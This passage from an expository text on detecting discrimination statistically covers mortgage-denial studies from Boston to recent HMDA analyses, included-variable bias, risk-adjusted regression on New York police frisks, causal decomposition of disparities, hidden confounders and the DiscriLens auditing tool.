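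The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston went and got those facts. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, describe how the bank asked 131 local lenders for 38 further items on every Black and Hispanic applicant for a conventional mortgage in 1990, and on a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. From the few lenders that kept track of their costs, the researchers estimated about an hour's work and $30 per application. The final sample contained 3,062 applications to buy a home. Lenders had denied 28.1% of the 722 Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3% of the 2,340 white applicants. (Studies of mortgages usually count denials, so a positive gap means that lenders turned down the minority group more often.)

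The lenders were partly right, since minority applicants had less wealth, made smaller down payments and had weaker credit histories. The study's summary figures imply that about 31% of them had a poor credit history, compared with 17% of white applicants. Among white applicants, lenders denied about 23% of those with a poor history and 8% of the rest. Multiplying these two differences shows that this one yes-or-no attribute could account for roughly 2 of the 18 percentage points between the groups' denial rates. The researchers also had finer measures of credit history and many other attributes.

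They fitted a *logistic regression*, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict denial from race and a dozen other variables. These included debt relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, late payments, bankruptcies, self-employment and the risk of unemployment in the applicant's industry. Controlling for the other variables reduced the ratio of minority to white denial rates from 2.7 to about 1.6. Minority applicants with the same characteristics as the white applicants would have been denied 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the white applicants.

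In its later summary of the study, the Boston Fed (2020) gives a remaining gap of just over 8 percentage points. Lenders denied 28% of minority applicants, and the summary estimates that they would have denied 20% of white applicants with the same characteristics. The choice of whose characteristics to use matters because race made little difference to flawless applications. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with unblemished credentials. But more than four in five applicants had some flaw, and in those cases lenders had discretion and seemed more willing to make allowances for white applicants.

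The original HMDA fields omitted most of what drove the decisions. Lenders denied 9.9% of applicants whose debt payments took up to 36% of their income, and 38.8% of those whose payments took more than 40%. A model with only race, sex, income and loan amount predicted denial rates of 14.0% and 16.2% for these groups. The full model predicted 10.6% and 32.3%, which is much closer to the actual rates but still too low for the most indebted applicants.

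Critics argued that the study still omitted relevant variables, used the wrong model and contained errors in the data. Browne replied in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?* that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage after she had accounted for the concerns of some of the strongest critics. Another objection did not depend on which variables the study controlled for. According to Browne's co-author Geoffrey Tootell, the economist Gary Becker and others believed that default rates would explain the lenders' decisions. If lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they accepted should default less often than white borrowers.

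This *outcome test* is attractive because the analyst does not need to know what the lender knew. But it compares averages, while discrimination affects the applicants near the lender's cut-off. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, imagine white applicants who have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants who have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to everyone above 90% applies the same standard to both groups, yet its Black borrowers repay more often, so the test wrongly suggests that Black applicants faced a higher standard. The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose the bank requires a 94% chance of repaying from Black applicants but only 90% from white applicants, and that some Black applicants have a 95% chance and others 92%. If the white borrowers all have a 95%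 chance, both groups of borrowers repay equally often, although the bank has turned away Black applicants who met the white standard.

### The Markup's analysis without credit scores

For decades after the Boston study, the public HMDA data lacked three of the variables that lenders considered most important: the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio and the credit score. The Dodd-Frank Act led to the release of the first two, starting with applications from 2018. The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation, tested whether accounting for these new fields would eliminate the racial gap.

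*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) analyses about 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional mortgages, meaning those without government insurance, from people buying a home to live in. The reporters fitted a logistic regression with 17 variables covering the applicant's race, sex, age and income, the loan and the property, the lender and the neighbourhood. The article reports that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as similar white applicants, 1.7 times for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

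These figures are odds ratios, and the odds of a denial are the probability of a denial divided by the probability of a loan. If a lender denies 10% of white applicants with a given profile, their odds of denial are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives 1 to 5, or a denial rate of about 17%. The lender would therefore be about 1.7 times as likely to deny a Black applicant with the same profile. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of denial rates grows where denials are more common.

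Lenders objected that The Markup's data still lacked the most important variables. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* lists credit scores and credit histories as missing, and criticizes the exclusion of government-backed loans, which are designed for borrowers with lower scores and small down payments. Fairway, one of seven lenders where The Markup reported especially wide gaps, told the reporters that its own analysis controlled for credit and found no statistically significant disparity.

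The Markup could not add credit scores to its analysis because the CFPB removes them from the public files. CBS News repeated The Markup's explanation that the mortgage industry had lobbied for their removal, citing privacy. According to Martinez, the median credit score of Black applicants for standard conventional mortgages was 35 points below that of white applicants. The CFPB, which has the scores, had found higher denial rates for people of colour after controlling for them. Adding the scores would therefore probably have shrunk the gap without closing it, but no one could calculate by how much from the public data.

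An attribute can also be included in the data but recorded too coarsely. The Markup sorted debt-to-income ratios into four categories, with the highest at 50% or more. Applicants in that category had about 46 times the odds of denial of those in the lowest, and lenders approved white applicants in it at more than twice the rate of Black applicants. If the Black applicants in that category tended to have higher ratios than the white applicants, part of the gap in approval rates would be due to debt. The public files give exact ratios only between 36% and 49%, so the data are least precise in the range where debt mattered most.

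The Markup also found that lenders approved Black applicants with incomes above $100,000 less often than white applicants with lower incomes in the same debt category, except in the highest debt category. However, income may be a poor guide to creditworthiness. In the Boston data, approved and denied white applicants had almost the same median income, since people with lower incomes mostly buy cheaper homes. An attribute with so little effect on decisions has a d near zero, and a group's advantage in it does little to offset a disadvantage in another attribute.

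### The confidential data

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, had the files that The Markup lacked. The *Journal of Finance* published their study in 2025. As Federal Reserve economists, they could use the confidential HMDA data for 2018 and 2019, which include credit scores, and they studied applications for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, both to buy homes and to refinance them. Their results show what each addition does to the gap between a minority group's denial rate and the white rate, in percentage points:

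| Controls | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Fields available before 2018, such as income, loan amount and county | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Credit score added | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios added | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Identity of the lender added | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Automated recommendation added, for applications that had one | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

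The industry's complaint about missing credit scores had merit, since adding the score alone removed 3.4 points of the remaining 8.4-point gap between Black and white applicants. The exact share depends on the order in which the analyst adds the columns, because credit scores overlap with the other measures of risk.

The Asian column is a real example of favourable characteristics partly concealing a disparity. Asian applicants had higher incomes on average than white applicants, and in the raw data lenders denied them only 1.2 percentage points more often. When the economists compared applicants with similar incomes, loans and locations, the gap almost tripled. Later controls reduced it, but it remained larger than in the raw data.

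The last row adds *automated underwriting systems*, which are programs that assess an application and recommend whether to approve it. They come from government-related bodies such as Fannie Mae. Almost 9 million applications in the study had gone through one. In this group, lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The programs may not use race or neighbourhood, but they do use facts missing from the HMDA data, such as the applicant's cash reserves. Lenders may overrule them.

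The economists used these programs to look for attributes missing from their data. After every available control, the programs still recommended Black applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than white applicants. Because the programs did not use race, the difference had to come from other facts about the applications. The gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants were close to zero. The method reveals only hidden attributes that the programs use, so it cannot rule out differences in others, such as how well applicants documented their income.

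A second test compared the 100 largest lenders. The economists measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants after all the controls. A stricter lender presumably requires more of applicants on hidden attributes, which means a larger d. If minority applicants do worse on those attributes, so that m is not zero, the strictest lenders should have the largest unexplained gaps. They did, with a correlation of 0.63 between strictness and the Black–white gap. The gap averaged 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points at the most lenient third. Stricter lenders did not appear to attract riskier applicants, and in a smaller sample fewer of their borrowers fell behind on payments.

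Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the remaining 1 to 2 points overstate the role of discrimination. The evidence supports this conclusion for part of the gap, but a lender that rejects more people also has more opportunities to apply a double standard, which would also produce a correlation with strictness. Bhutta and colleagues found no sign that human prejudice drove the gap at online lenders, where applicants do not meet a loan officer. Unexplained denials of Black applicants were more common at these lenders.

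One of the hidden attributes may itself reflect unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed the extra denials to applications that were incomplete or that they could not verify. In a separate survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to report redoing paperwork because of processing delays. If staff give Black applicants less help, a missing document is partly the lender's doing and, like a biased interviewer's scores, does not justify the denial.

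The remaining gap is much smaller than the one in Boston. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall to better compliance with fair-lending law and note that automated underwriting has spread since then. Their sample covers the whole country and includes refinancing and government-backed loans, so the comparison with Boston's conventional home loans is only approximate.

### Whether a credit score should count as resolving

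The drop from 8.4 to 5.0 points is a statistical explanation of the gap, but it removes suspicion of discrimination only if the credit score is a resolving attribute. Lenders have a strong case that it is. A score summarises how someone has repaid past debts, which bears directly on whether they will repay the next one. The American Bankers Association also told The Markup that the law requires lenders to consider credit scores and histories.

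The case against the label concerns how credit scores are produced. National Mortgage News reported the argument that people of colour have historically had less access to banks and to the assets that build a credit record. Traditional assessments also left out rental payments, according to this argument, so paying rent on time for 15 years could add little to a person's record. Employer discrimination can also lower a score if it causes a person to fall behind on debts.

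Credit scores may also be less accurate for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers with property and mortgage records. They estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would roughly halve the disparities in loan approval for disadvantaged groups.

A lender should give less weight to an unreliable score. Suppose two applicants are both 60 points more creditworthy than average, and the lender approves anyone it estimates to be at least 40 points above average. Among people with long credit histories, 80% of the variation in scores might reflect real differences, so the lender would on average estimate such an applicant's advantage at 80% of its true size, or 48 points. If the figure for people with thin records is 50%, an equally creditworthy applicant would get an estimate of 30 points on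 average and be turned down. Controlling for the score would make this outcome look fair, since the lender treats equally informative files alike.

The label therefore depends on whose conduct is in question. Bhutta and colleagues ask whether lenders treat applicants with identical risk factors differently because of race, so they must control for the score. They do not assess whether each factor deserves its weight, and they note that the differences in risk they control for may result partly from discrimination elsewhere. Someone studying the whole credit system would have reason to leave the score out, or at least to report the gap with and without it.

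### Controlling for too much

Adding an attribute to the analysis removes its d × m from the measured disparity, whether or not treating it as resolving is justified. Adding one without good justification is the opposite of omitting a relevant factor. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this error *included-variable bias*.

His example is the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, which had little to do with job performance. Suppose a company promotes half of its workers with diplomas and none of those without, and that 60% of white workers but only 20% of Black workers have one. It then promotes 30% of white workers and 10% of Black workers, a 20-point gap. If an analyst controls for diplomas, the gap disappears, because the company treats Black and white workers with the same education alike. But the Black workers would be complaining about the diploma requirement itself.

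Controlling for neighbourhood poses the same danger in lending. Under *redlining*, lenders refused loans in areas where many Black people or immigrants lived, so an analyst who compared only applicants from the same area would have found nothing wrong. The Boston researchers faced a subtler version of this problem with private mortgage insurance. An insurer's refusal almost guaranteed that the lender would refuse too, but the insurers might themselves have discriminated. The researchers controlled for these refusals to avoid blaming lenders for insurers' decisions, and found that leaving out this control made little difference to the estimated effect of race.

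Many attributes are partly legitimate and partly a stand-in for race, so an analyst who must include or exclude the whole attribute will be wrong either way. Ayres proposed including such attributes but capping their influence at a justifiable level, which is hard to determine. Jung and colleagues use the data to weight each attribute according to how well it predicts the outcome the decision-maker legitimately cares about.

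### Risk-adjusted regression on New York police stops

Jung and colleagues tested their method, *risk-adjusted regression*, on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they stop, quickly patting down the outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. The decision to frisk suits the method because it has a clear purpose and a recorded result. Officers frisked 44% of the white, 57% of the Black and 58% of the Hispanic people they stopped.

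The first step is to estimate each person's risk, the probability that a frisk would find a weapon. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on people whom officers had frisked in 2008 and 2009, using everything recorded before the frisk, including race. Race belongs in this step because leaving out a protected attribute can bias the estimates. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that leaves out sex would overstate women's risk of reoffending.

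The second step applies the model to all the stops from 2010 and 2011 and compares people of similar risk. The researchers fitted a logistic regression in which only group and estimated risk predict the frisk:

log-odds of a frisk = θ(group) + g(risk)

Here g is a flexible curve, and θ, which is zero for white people, measures how much a group's log-odds exceed theirs at the same risk. The other attributes enter only through the estimate of risk. The results differ sharply from those of a "kitchen-sink" regression, which controls for every recorded attribute separately:

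| Odds of a frisk relative to white people | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded attributes | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Risk only | about 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger than it was in the raw data. Among the people officers stopped, the model estimated the chance of finding a weapon at 2.7% for white people, 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people, so officers acting on risk alone would have frisked white people more often. The kitchen-sink regression gave a much smaller disparity because it also controlled for reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which did little to predict who had a weapon.

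A simulation shows that both regressions can be correct because they measure different things. The researchers generated 10 million artificial stops in which the decision to frisk depended on the recorded attributes and not on race. The kitchen-sink regression correctly found almost no difference between groups. Compared with white people of equal risk, Black people still had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked and Hispanic people 1.7 times, and risk-adjusted regression recovered those figures almost exactly. The kitchen-sink regression measures disparate treatment, or acting on race itself, while risk-adjusted regression measures disparate impact.

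The third step deals with attributes that officers saw but did not record. A nervous answer, for example, might reveal that someone has a weapon and also prompt a frisk. The people officers frisked would then be riskier than their records suggest, and a model trained on them would overestimate everyone else's risk. The researchers therefore assumed a hidden yes-or-no attribute and chose values for three quantities: how common it is in each racial group, how much it raises the odds of a frisk, and how much it raises the odds of finding a weapon. Given these values, the data determine the remaining quantities in the model.

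Suppose officers frisked half the people in one type of stop and found weapons on 2% of those they frisked. Suppose also that half the people stopped have the hidden attribute, and that it triples both the odds of being frisked and the odds of having a weapon. Officers must then have frisked about 63% of people with the attribute and 37% of those without it. Because the two groups are the same size, about 63% of the people frisked had the attribute. The 2% overall rate among them implies a weapon risk of about 2.6% with the attribute and 0.9% without it. Only 37% of the people who were not frisked had the attribute, so their average risk is about 1.5%, instead of the 2% that the model would have assigned them.

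Jung and colleagues repeated this calculation for every stop, recomputed the disparity, and searched for its highest and lowest values. They let the hidden attribute be rare or universal in each group and raise either odds by any factor up to three. To test whether three was enough, they deleted 20 recorded reasons for suspicion from the artificial stops, and the resulting ranges easily contained the true disparities. In the real data, even at the lowest values, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people of equal risk, with or without controls for location. A hidden attribute with a stronger effect could still overturn that result, and the deletion test is reassuring only if the information officers didn't record mattered no more than the information they did.

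The method also requires a measurable purpose. If a weapon near a school matters more than one elsewhere, or if frisks in some districts deter crime, the probability of finding a weapon does not capture everything officers may legitimately consider. Controlling for location allows for these considerations but may bring back some included-variable bias.

A single figure for each group can conceal how treatment differs across levels of risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true at high risk. Which group they treated more harshly depends on how the analyst averages across levels of risk, and disparate-impact law does not specify how to do that. Officers also did not respond strongly to risk, since they frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people they stopped.

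## How a hidden common cause misleads a causal test of discrimination

The mortgage studies measured how much of a disparity remained after adjustments. A causal test also estimates how much of the gap the protected attribute produced, and along which path. A hidden common cause can make these estimates wrong in two ways. If it is linked to both the protected attribute and the outcome, it creates a gap that the attribute did not cause. If it influences a mediator and the outcome, an analyst can measure the total effect correctly but still divide it wrongly between the direct and indirect paths.

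### Spurious effects

Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, imagine a hiring system that critics suspect of political bias. In their example, richer candidates tend to be more conservative. They are also more likely to be selected, because they can afford better-known universities and expensive training.

Suppose that 70% of conservative candidates and 30% of liberal ones are well off, and that the system selects 60% of well-off candidates and 20% of the others, whatever their politics. It therefore selects 48% of conservatives and 32% of liberals. The risk difference for liberals is −16 percentage points, even though changing a liberal candidate's politics would not change their chances.

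Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim gave this kind of gap a name in 2018. A *spurious effect* is the part of a disparity that comes through a *back-door path*, which is a path between the protected attribute and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the attribute. Here the path is politics ← wealth → selection. Zhang and Bareinboim separate spurious effects from direct and indirect ones by comparing four rates, two of which are counterfactual:

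| Rate | Whose rate it is | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | The comparison group, as things are | P(R = 1 given A = 0) |
| P₁ | The protected group, had its members belonged to the comparison group | P(R[A←0] = 1 given A = 1) |
| P₂ | The protected group with its actual mediators, had the decision-maker treated its members as the comparison group | P(R[A←0, M←M[A←1]] = 1 given A = 1) |
| P₃ | The protected group, as things are | P(R = 1 given A = 1) |

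The spurious effect is P₁ − P₀, the indirect effect is P₂ − P₁ and the direct effect is P₃ − P₂. Together they make up the whole risk difference:

P₃ − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + (P₃ − P₂)

Zhang and Bareinboim call this the causal explanation formula. They define the direct effect the other way round, as P₂ − P₃, and subtract it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes that term as the advantage the group would have gained without direct discrimination. In the political example, P₁ is 32%, the same as P₃, so the whole gap is spurious.

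A spurious effect can also hide discrimination. In a worked example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the direct effect of being female is −1/6 and the indirect effect is zero, but a spurious effect of +1/6 favours women. Someone who looked only at the raw rates could easily miss the direct effect.

*Causal Fairness Analysis*, which Bareinboim wrote with Drago Plečko, applies the split to risk scores from Broward County, Florida, where non-White people were 9 percentage points more likely to be classed as high risk. Race was associated with age and sex in these data, so some of the gap could be spurious. Some could be indirect, through earlier offences, and some could be a direct effect of race on the score. An analyst who knows everyone's age can compare people of the same age. Without the ages, P₁ is unknown and the analyst cannot separate the spurious part from the rest.

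Researchers disagree about whether spurious effects are discrimination. Binkytė and colleagues say the correlation in their hiring example should not count as discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim include spurious effects among the disparities that disparate-impact law addresses, unless business necessity excuses them. The hiring example is harder to excuse because the system takes socio-economic status itself as an input, and an employer could defend selecting people for their training more easily than for their wealth. Someone who objects to both would still want to know that the system does not respond to politics, since the remedy would be different.

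### The size of the confounding bias

When all the relationships are linear, a short formula gives the size of the spurious part. Let U be the hidden common cause. It affects the protected attribute with strength β and the outcome with strength γ. The attribute has a direct effect α on the outcome, and an indirect effect δλ through a mediator. Binkytė and colleagues use a rule published by the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921, which adds up the contributions of all the open paths between two variables. If an analyst regresses the outcome on the protected attribute alone, the coefficient is

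α + δλ + βγ × var(U)/var(A)

where var is the variance. The last term is the confounding bias. If the analyst rescales every variable to a variance of 1, it is simply βγ. For example, strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 give a bias of 0.2, enough to conceal a real effect of −0.2.

For yes-or-no variables, the bias is the raw risk difference minus the average of the risk differences at each value of U, weighted by how common each value is in the population. Suppose that U raises the rate of the outcome by d₁ in the protected group and d₀ in the comparison group, that it is m more common in the protected group, and that this group makes up a share q of the population. The bias is then

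m × [(1 − q) × d₁ + q × d₀]

If U has the same effect d in both groups, this reduces to the d × m of the previous section.

We can check this against the earlier example of the teachers, where the protected attribute is having a weak class and U is being in a high-income neighbourhood. Such neighbourhoods contain 20% of weak classes and 80% of strong ones, so m is −0.6. Being in one raises the firing rate by 24 points for teachers of weak classes and 4.75 points for the others. Half the classes are weak, so the average increase is 14.375 points and the bias is −0.6 × 14.375, or about −8.6 points. The true effect of a weak class was 13% minus 4.4%, or +8.6 points, so the bias cancelled it and the raw difference was zero.

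### A false direct effect

Controlling for more variables does not always help. Suppose a company's pay depends on job grade and skill but not on sex. Let A = 1 for women, let M be an employee's grade, U their skill and Y their pay, all measured from an average:

M = −A + U + e

Y = M + U

Women are one grade lower than equally skilled men. The term e is luck in promotion. Skill and luck have equal variance and are unrelated to sex. The company records sex, grade and pay, but not skill.

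An analyst who wants the direct effect of sex on pay might compare men and women in the same grade. But a woman who reached the same grade as a man did so despite the one-grade deduction, so her skill and luck together must be one unit higher than his. Since skill and luck vary equally, on average half of that unit is skill. The best linear estimate of her skill from her record is

U ≈ (M + A)/2

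and putting this into the equation for pay gives

Y ≈ M + (M + A)/2 = 1.5M + 0.5A

The regression gives sex a coefficient of +0.5, although sex has no direct effect on pay. An analyst might conclude that the company favours women within each grade. If the company instead paid women 0.5 less than men with the same grade and skill, the coefficient would be zero and the analyst would find nothing wrong.

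Leaving grade out of the regression gives a coefficient of −1, which is the correct total effect of sex. Controlling for grade splits this into a direct effect of +0.5 and an indirect effect of −1.5. This happens because grade is a *collider*, a variable where two arrows on a path meet, on the path A → M ← U → Y. A collider normally blocks its path, but controlling for it creates an association between its causes, so sex is associated with skill among people in the same grade.

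More generally, let δ be the effect of the protected attribute on the mediator, η the effect of the hidden cause on the mediator and γ its direct effect on the outcome. If the true direct effect is α, the regression gives

α − δηγ × var(U) / (η² × var(U) + var(e))

If the protected attribute lowers the mediator and the hidden cause raises both the mediator and the outcome, the error is positive. A comparison within grades then makes the protected group's treatment look better than it is. This pattern is probably common, since whatever helps people reach a good position often also helps them once they are there. If the hidden cause instead raises either the mediator or the outcome and lowers the other, the error is negative.

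### Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis

Department choice has the same position in the Berkeley graph as job grade in the pay example. In an exchange with Bickel published in the 1977 book *Statistics and Public Policy*, William Kruskal objected that comparisons within departments would be misleading if department choice and admission had a common cause, such as the applicant's state of residence. Bhadane and colleagues add another possible common cause, department-specific technical skills, which could affect both where people apply and whether they get in.

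These invented figures show how Kruskal's objection could work. Half of the 200 men and half of the 200 women come from California, so residence is unrelated to sex.

| Department | Home | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | California | 90 | 80% | 40 | 70% |
| Easier | Elsewhere | 60 | 30% | 10 | 20% |
| Harder | California | 10 | 70% | 60 | 60% |
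| Harder | Elsewhere | 40 | 20% | 90 | 10% |

In every row, the department admits women at a rate 10 points below men's. This gap is hidden without the home-state column, because the easier department admits 60% of each sex overall (90 of 150 men and 30 of 50 women) and the harder one admits 30% of each (15 of 50 men and 45 of 150 women). Across both departments, women's admission rate is 15 points lower than men's. Of those 15 points, 10 are a direct effect of sex and 5 come from women choosing the harder department more often, but without home state, department choice seems to explain all 15.

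The discrimination is hidden because, in both departments, the share of Californians is 20 points higher among women than among men. Coming from California raises the chance of admission by 50 points, so this difference adds 10 points to women's admission rate relative to men's, which exactly offsets the penalty. This is a very strong preference for Californians, and a weaker one would have concealed less. Kruskal's objection therefore shows that equal admission rates within departments are not enough to rule out discrimination by Berkeley's committees, though it does not show that they discriminated.

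Bhadane and colleagues say that the many later fairness papers that use the Berkeley case do not address this objection. When they allowed for a hidden common cause of department choice and admission, however strong or weak, they concluded that the fairness of the admissions could not be determined from the available data.

### Building a fair predictor from residuals

Hidden common causes also affect attempts to build a system that is fair by design. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, use the example of a law school that wants to predict applicants' first-year grades. It has their earlier grade-point average G and their admission test score L. Race influences both of these, and G influences L. With invented coefficients and rescaled variables, the causal model might be

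G = −0.4A + ε₁

L = −0.3A + 0.5G + ε₂

where the errors ε₁ and ε₂ stand for everything else that affects each variable. The school can build a counterfactually fair predictor in three steps:

1. Estimate the coefficients of both equations from past applicants.
2. Calculate each applicant's *residuals*, which are the differences between their actual G and L and the values that the equations predict. These serve as estimates of the errors.
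3. Train a model to predict first-year grades from the residuals alone.

For example, an applicant from the protected group might have G = 0.6 and L = 0.5. The equations predict −0.4 and 0, so her residuals are 1.0 and 0.5. Had she belonged to the other group, with the same errors, her G and L would both have been 1.0. The equations would then have predicted 0 and 0.5, leaving the same residuals and therefore the same prediction. This holds for any model in step 3, however complicated, because none of its inputs depend on race.

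This guarantee assumes that the errors are independent. A hidden attribute such as a quiet place to study could raise both grades and test scores, which would make the errors correlated. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that the residuals are then no longer guaranteed to be independent of race.

The equations from the pay example show how this can happen. Let G = −A + U + e and L = G + U, so that U is part of both errors. Suppose the school correctly believes that race affects test scores only through earlier grades, and so regresses L on G alone. If half the applicants belong to the protected group and U and e each have a variance of 0.125, the slope is 1.25 instead of the true 1. The residual is

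L − 1.25G = 0.25A + 0.75U − 0.25e

This residual now depends on race. Moving an applicant out of the protected group would lower it by 0.25 and change the output of a predictor that used it.

In this case, adding race to the regression gives L ≈ 1.5G + 0.5A, with a residual of (U − e)/2, which no longer depends on race. But the school's model now contains the false direct effect of +0.5. A predictor designed to remove only the direct effect of race, and to keep the effect that passes through grades, would correct for an effect that does not exist.

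Including race in every equation does not help if the hidden attribute is linked to race. Suppose the protected group's grades are 1 unit lower on average, but race causes only 0.4 of this and the rest comes from the hidden common cause. The regression attributes the whole unit to race. If an applicant from the protected group had belonged to the other group, her grades would have been 0.4 higher, but the model predicts an increase of 1, so her residual would have been 0.6 lower.

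### When the protected attribute is the hidden common cause

A protected attribute that is missing from the data can itself be a hidden common cause. The predictor described earlier, μ(X − βZ), avoids proxy discrimination by subtracting the influence of a proxy Z from a feature X. This requires knowing β, the effect of Z on X. Kilbertus and colleagues warned in 2017 that regressing X on Z generally fails to recover β when the protected attribute influences both.

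Suppose Z = 1 for residents of a district where 70% of people belong to the protected group, compared with 20% elsewhere. Living there raises a feature by 2 points, and belonging to the group lowers it by 10:

X = −10A + 2Z + N

The average difference in X between residents and others is 2 − 10 × (0.7 − 0.2) = −3 points. An analyst without the column for group would take this as the effect of the district and add 3 points to every resident's X to cancel it. The corrected feature is −10A + 5Z + N, so moving into the district, the proxy, would now raise it by 5 points instead of 2. With the group column, the analyst could have regressed X on both A and Z and found the correct effect of 2 points.

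### Two worlds with the same data

*Observational criteria*, such as demographic parity, use only the joint distribution of the recorded variables. The 2017 theorem of Kilbertus and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that no such criterion can always determine whether the most accurate possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination without assumptions about the causal graph, even if the analyst has already specified the resolving attributes. The theorem also covers the most accurate predictor that satisfies *equalised odds*, meaning that its predictions are independent of group among people with the same true outcome.

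The proof describes two worlds that produce identical data but have different causal graphs. Both have a protected attribute A and an outcome Y, each equal to 1 or −1, and two features, X₁ and X₂. For example, Y could be whether someone repays a loan.

In one world, A influences X₁, which might be savings, and X₁ alone determines the chance of repayment, with log-odds of 2X₁. The best predictor of repayment is therefore X₁. The other feature, X₂ = X₁ − A, is a by-product.

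In the other world, A influences repayment directly, with log-odds of 2A. Repayment then leaves a trace in a credit record, X₂ = Y + noise, and X₁ is an index that adds group membership to the record, X₁ = A + X₂. The best predictor uses A and X₂. Given both, the log-odds of repayment are

2A + 2X₂ = 2X₁

so the predictor produces the same numbers as in the savings world. With the distribution of savings that Kilbertus and colleagues chose, every other relationship between the recorded variables matches too.

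Suppose X₁ is a resolving attribute. There is no unresolved discrimination in the savings world, where every path from A to the predictor passes through X₁, but there is in the second world, where A reaches the predictor without passing through X₁. No calculation from the data can distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited data and no hidden variables. The verdict also depends on how the predictor is built. In the second world, an engineer who fed it X₁ instead of A and X₂ would get identical predictions, but X₁ would then block the path under the definition.

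The proof depends on a coincidence in the second world, where the contributions of A and X₂ to the log-odds combine to exactly 2X₁. If the direct influence of A had been 3A, the log-odds would have been 2X₁ + A, and people with the same X₁ would have repaid at different rates depending on their group, which never happens in the savings world. The coincidence violates *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent in the data only where the structure of the graph makes them so. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that unresolved discrimination can be determined from data under certain known conditions.

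They also argue that violations of faithfulness are not unusual, because people who design predictors often create them on purpose. The predictor μ(X − βZ), for instance, is designed so that two influences of a proxy cancel. Bhadane and colleagues give a simpler example. A committee decides each case by tossing a fair coin, but whether heads means admission depends on the applicant's sex and department. Everyone has a 50% chance of admission, so no data on admissions would reveal any influence of sex. Yet if an applicant's sex had been different, and their department and coin toss the same, they would have received the opposite decision.

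An exact cancellation is less likely in nature, but a near-cancellation can still be hard to detect in a sample of ordinary size. The theorem therefore has some practical relevance even for analysts who accept faithfulness.

Hidden common causes make the problem worse because they do not need a coincidence. In the pay example, suppose that skill and luck follow normal distributions. The data on sex, grade and pay would then look exactly like data from a company where skill plays no part in either promotion or pay, and where

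M = −A + noise

Y = 1.5M + 0.5A + noise

with suitable amounts of independent noise. This second company really does favour women within each grade. Nothing cancels in its equations, so assuming faithfulness would not rule it out, and an analyst who also assumed that there were no hidden common causes would choose it every time. To tell the two companies apart, the analyst would need information that the three columns do not contain, such as a separate measure of skill.

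## Assuming that the recorded attributes explain a model's decisions

Auditing software has to work with whatever columns it receives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DiscriLens, their visual auditing tool, assumes that the recorded attributes account for most of a model's decisions. It uses a tolerance to cover the rest.

### How DiscriLens flags a group

DiscriLens starts with a table of people, the decisions about them and the user's choice of protected group. The decisions can be a model's predictions or the results in its training data. The software then takes four steps:

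1. An algorithm searches the data for the direct causes of the decision.
2. The software removes the protected attribute and any proxies from this list, and treats the remaining direct causes as resolving attributes. The user can edit the labels.
3. It sorts numerical attributes into ranges and forms strata from combinations of values. Each stratum must specify every resolving attribute and no proxy.
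4. It calculates the risk difference in each stratum, and flags the stratum if the difference exceeds a threshold τ in either direction.

Wang and colleagues' main demonstration uses data on students. The protected group is female students, and the favourable result is a test score above 69. They set the tolerance, τ, to 0.25, so a stratum passes unless its gap exceeds 25 percentage points. The tolerance is meant to allow for fluctuations that hidden attributes cause, but they acknowledge that this can fail if the data lack a protected or resolving attribute.

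### What a threshold can absorb

A measured risk difference is the true disparity t plus the hidden attribute's contribution, d × m. These invented cases show how the threshold handles the sum:

| Case | True disparity | Hidden contribution | Measured | Result at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair model | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | Flagged |
| Discriminatory model | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 | Passes |
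| Discriminatory model, nothing hidden | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | Passes |

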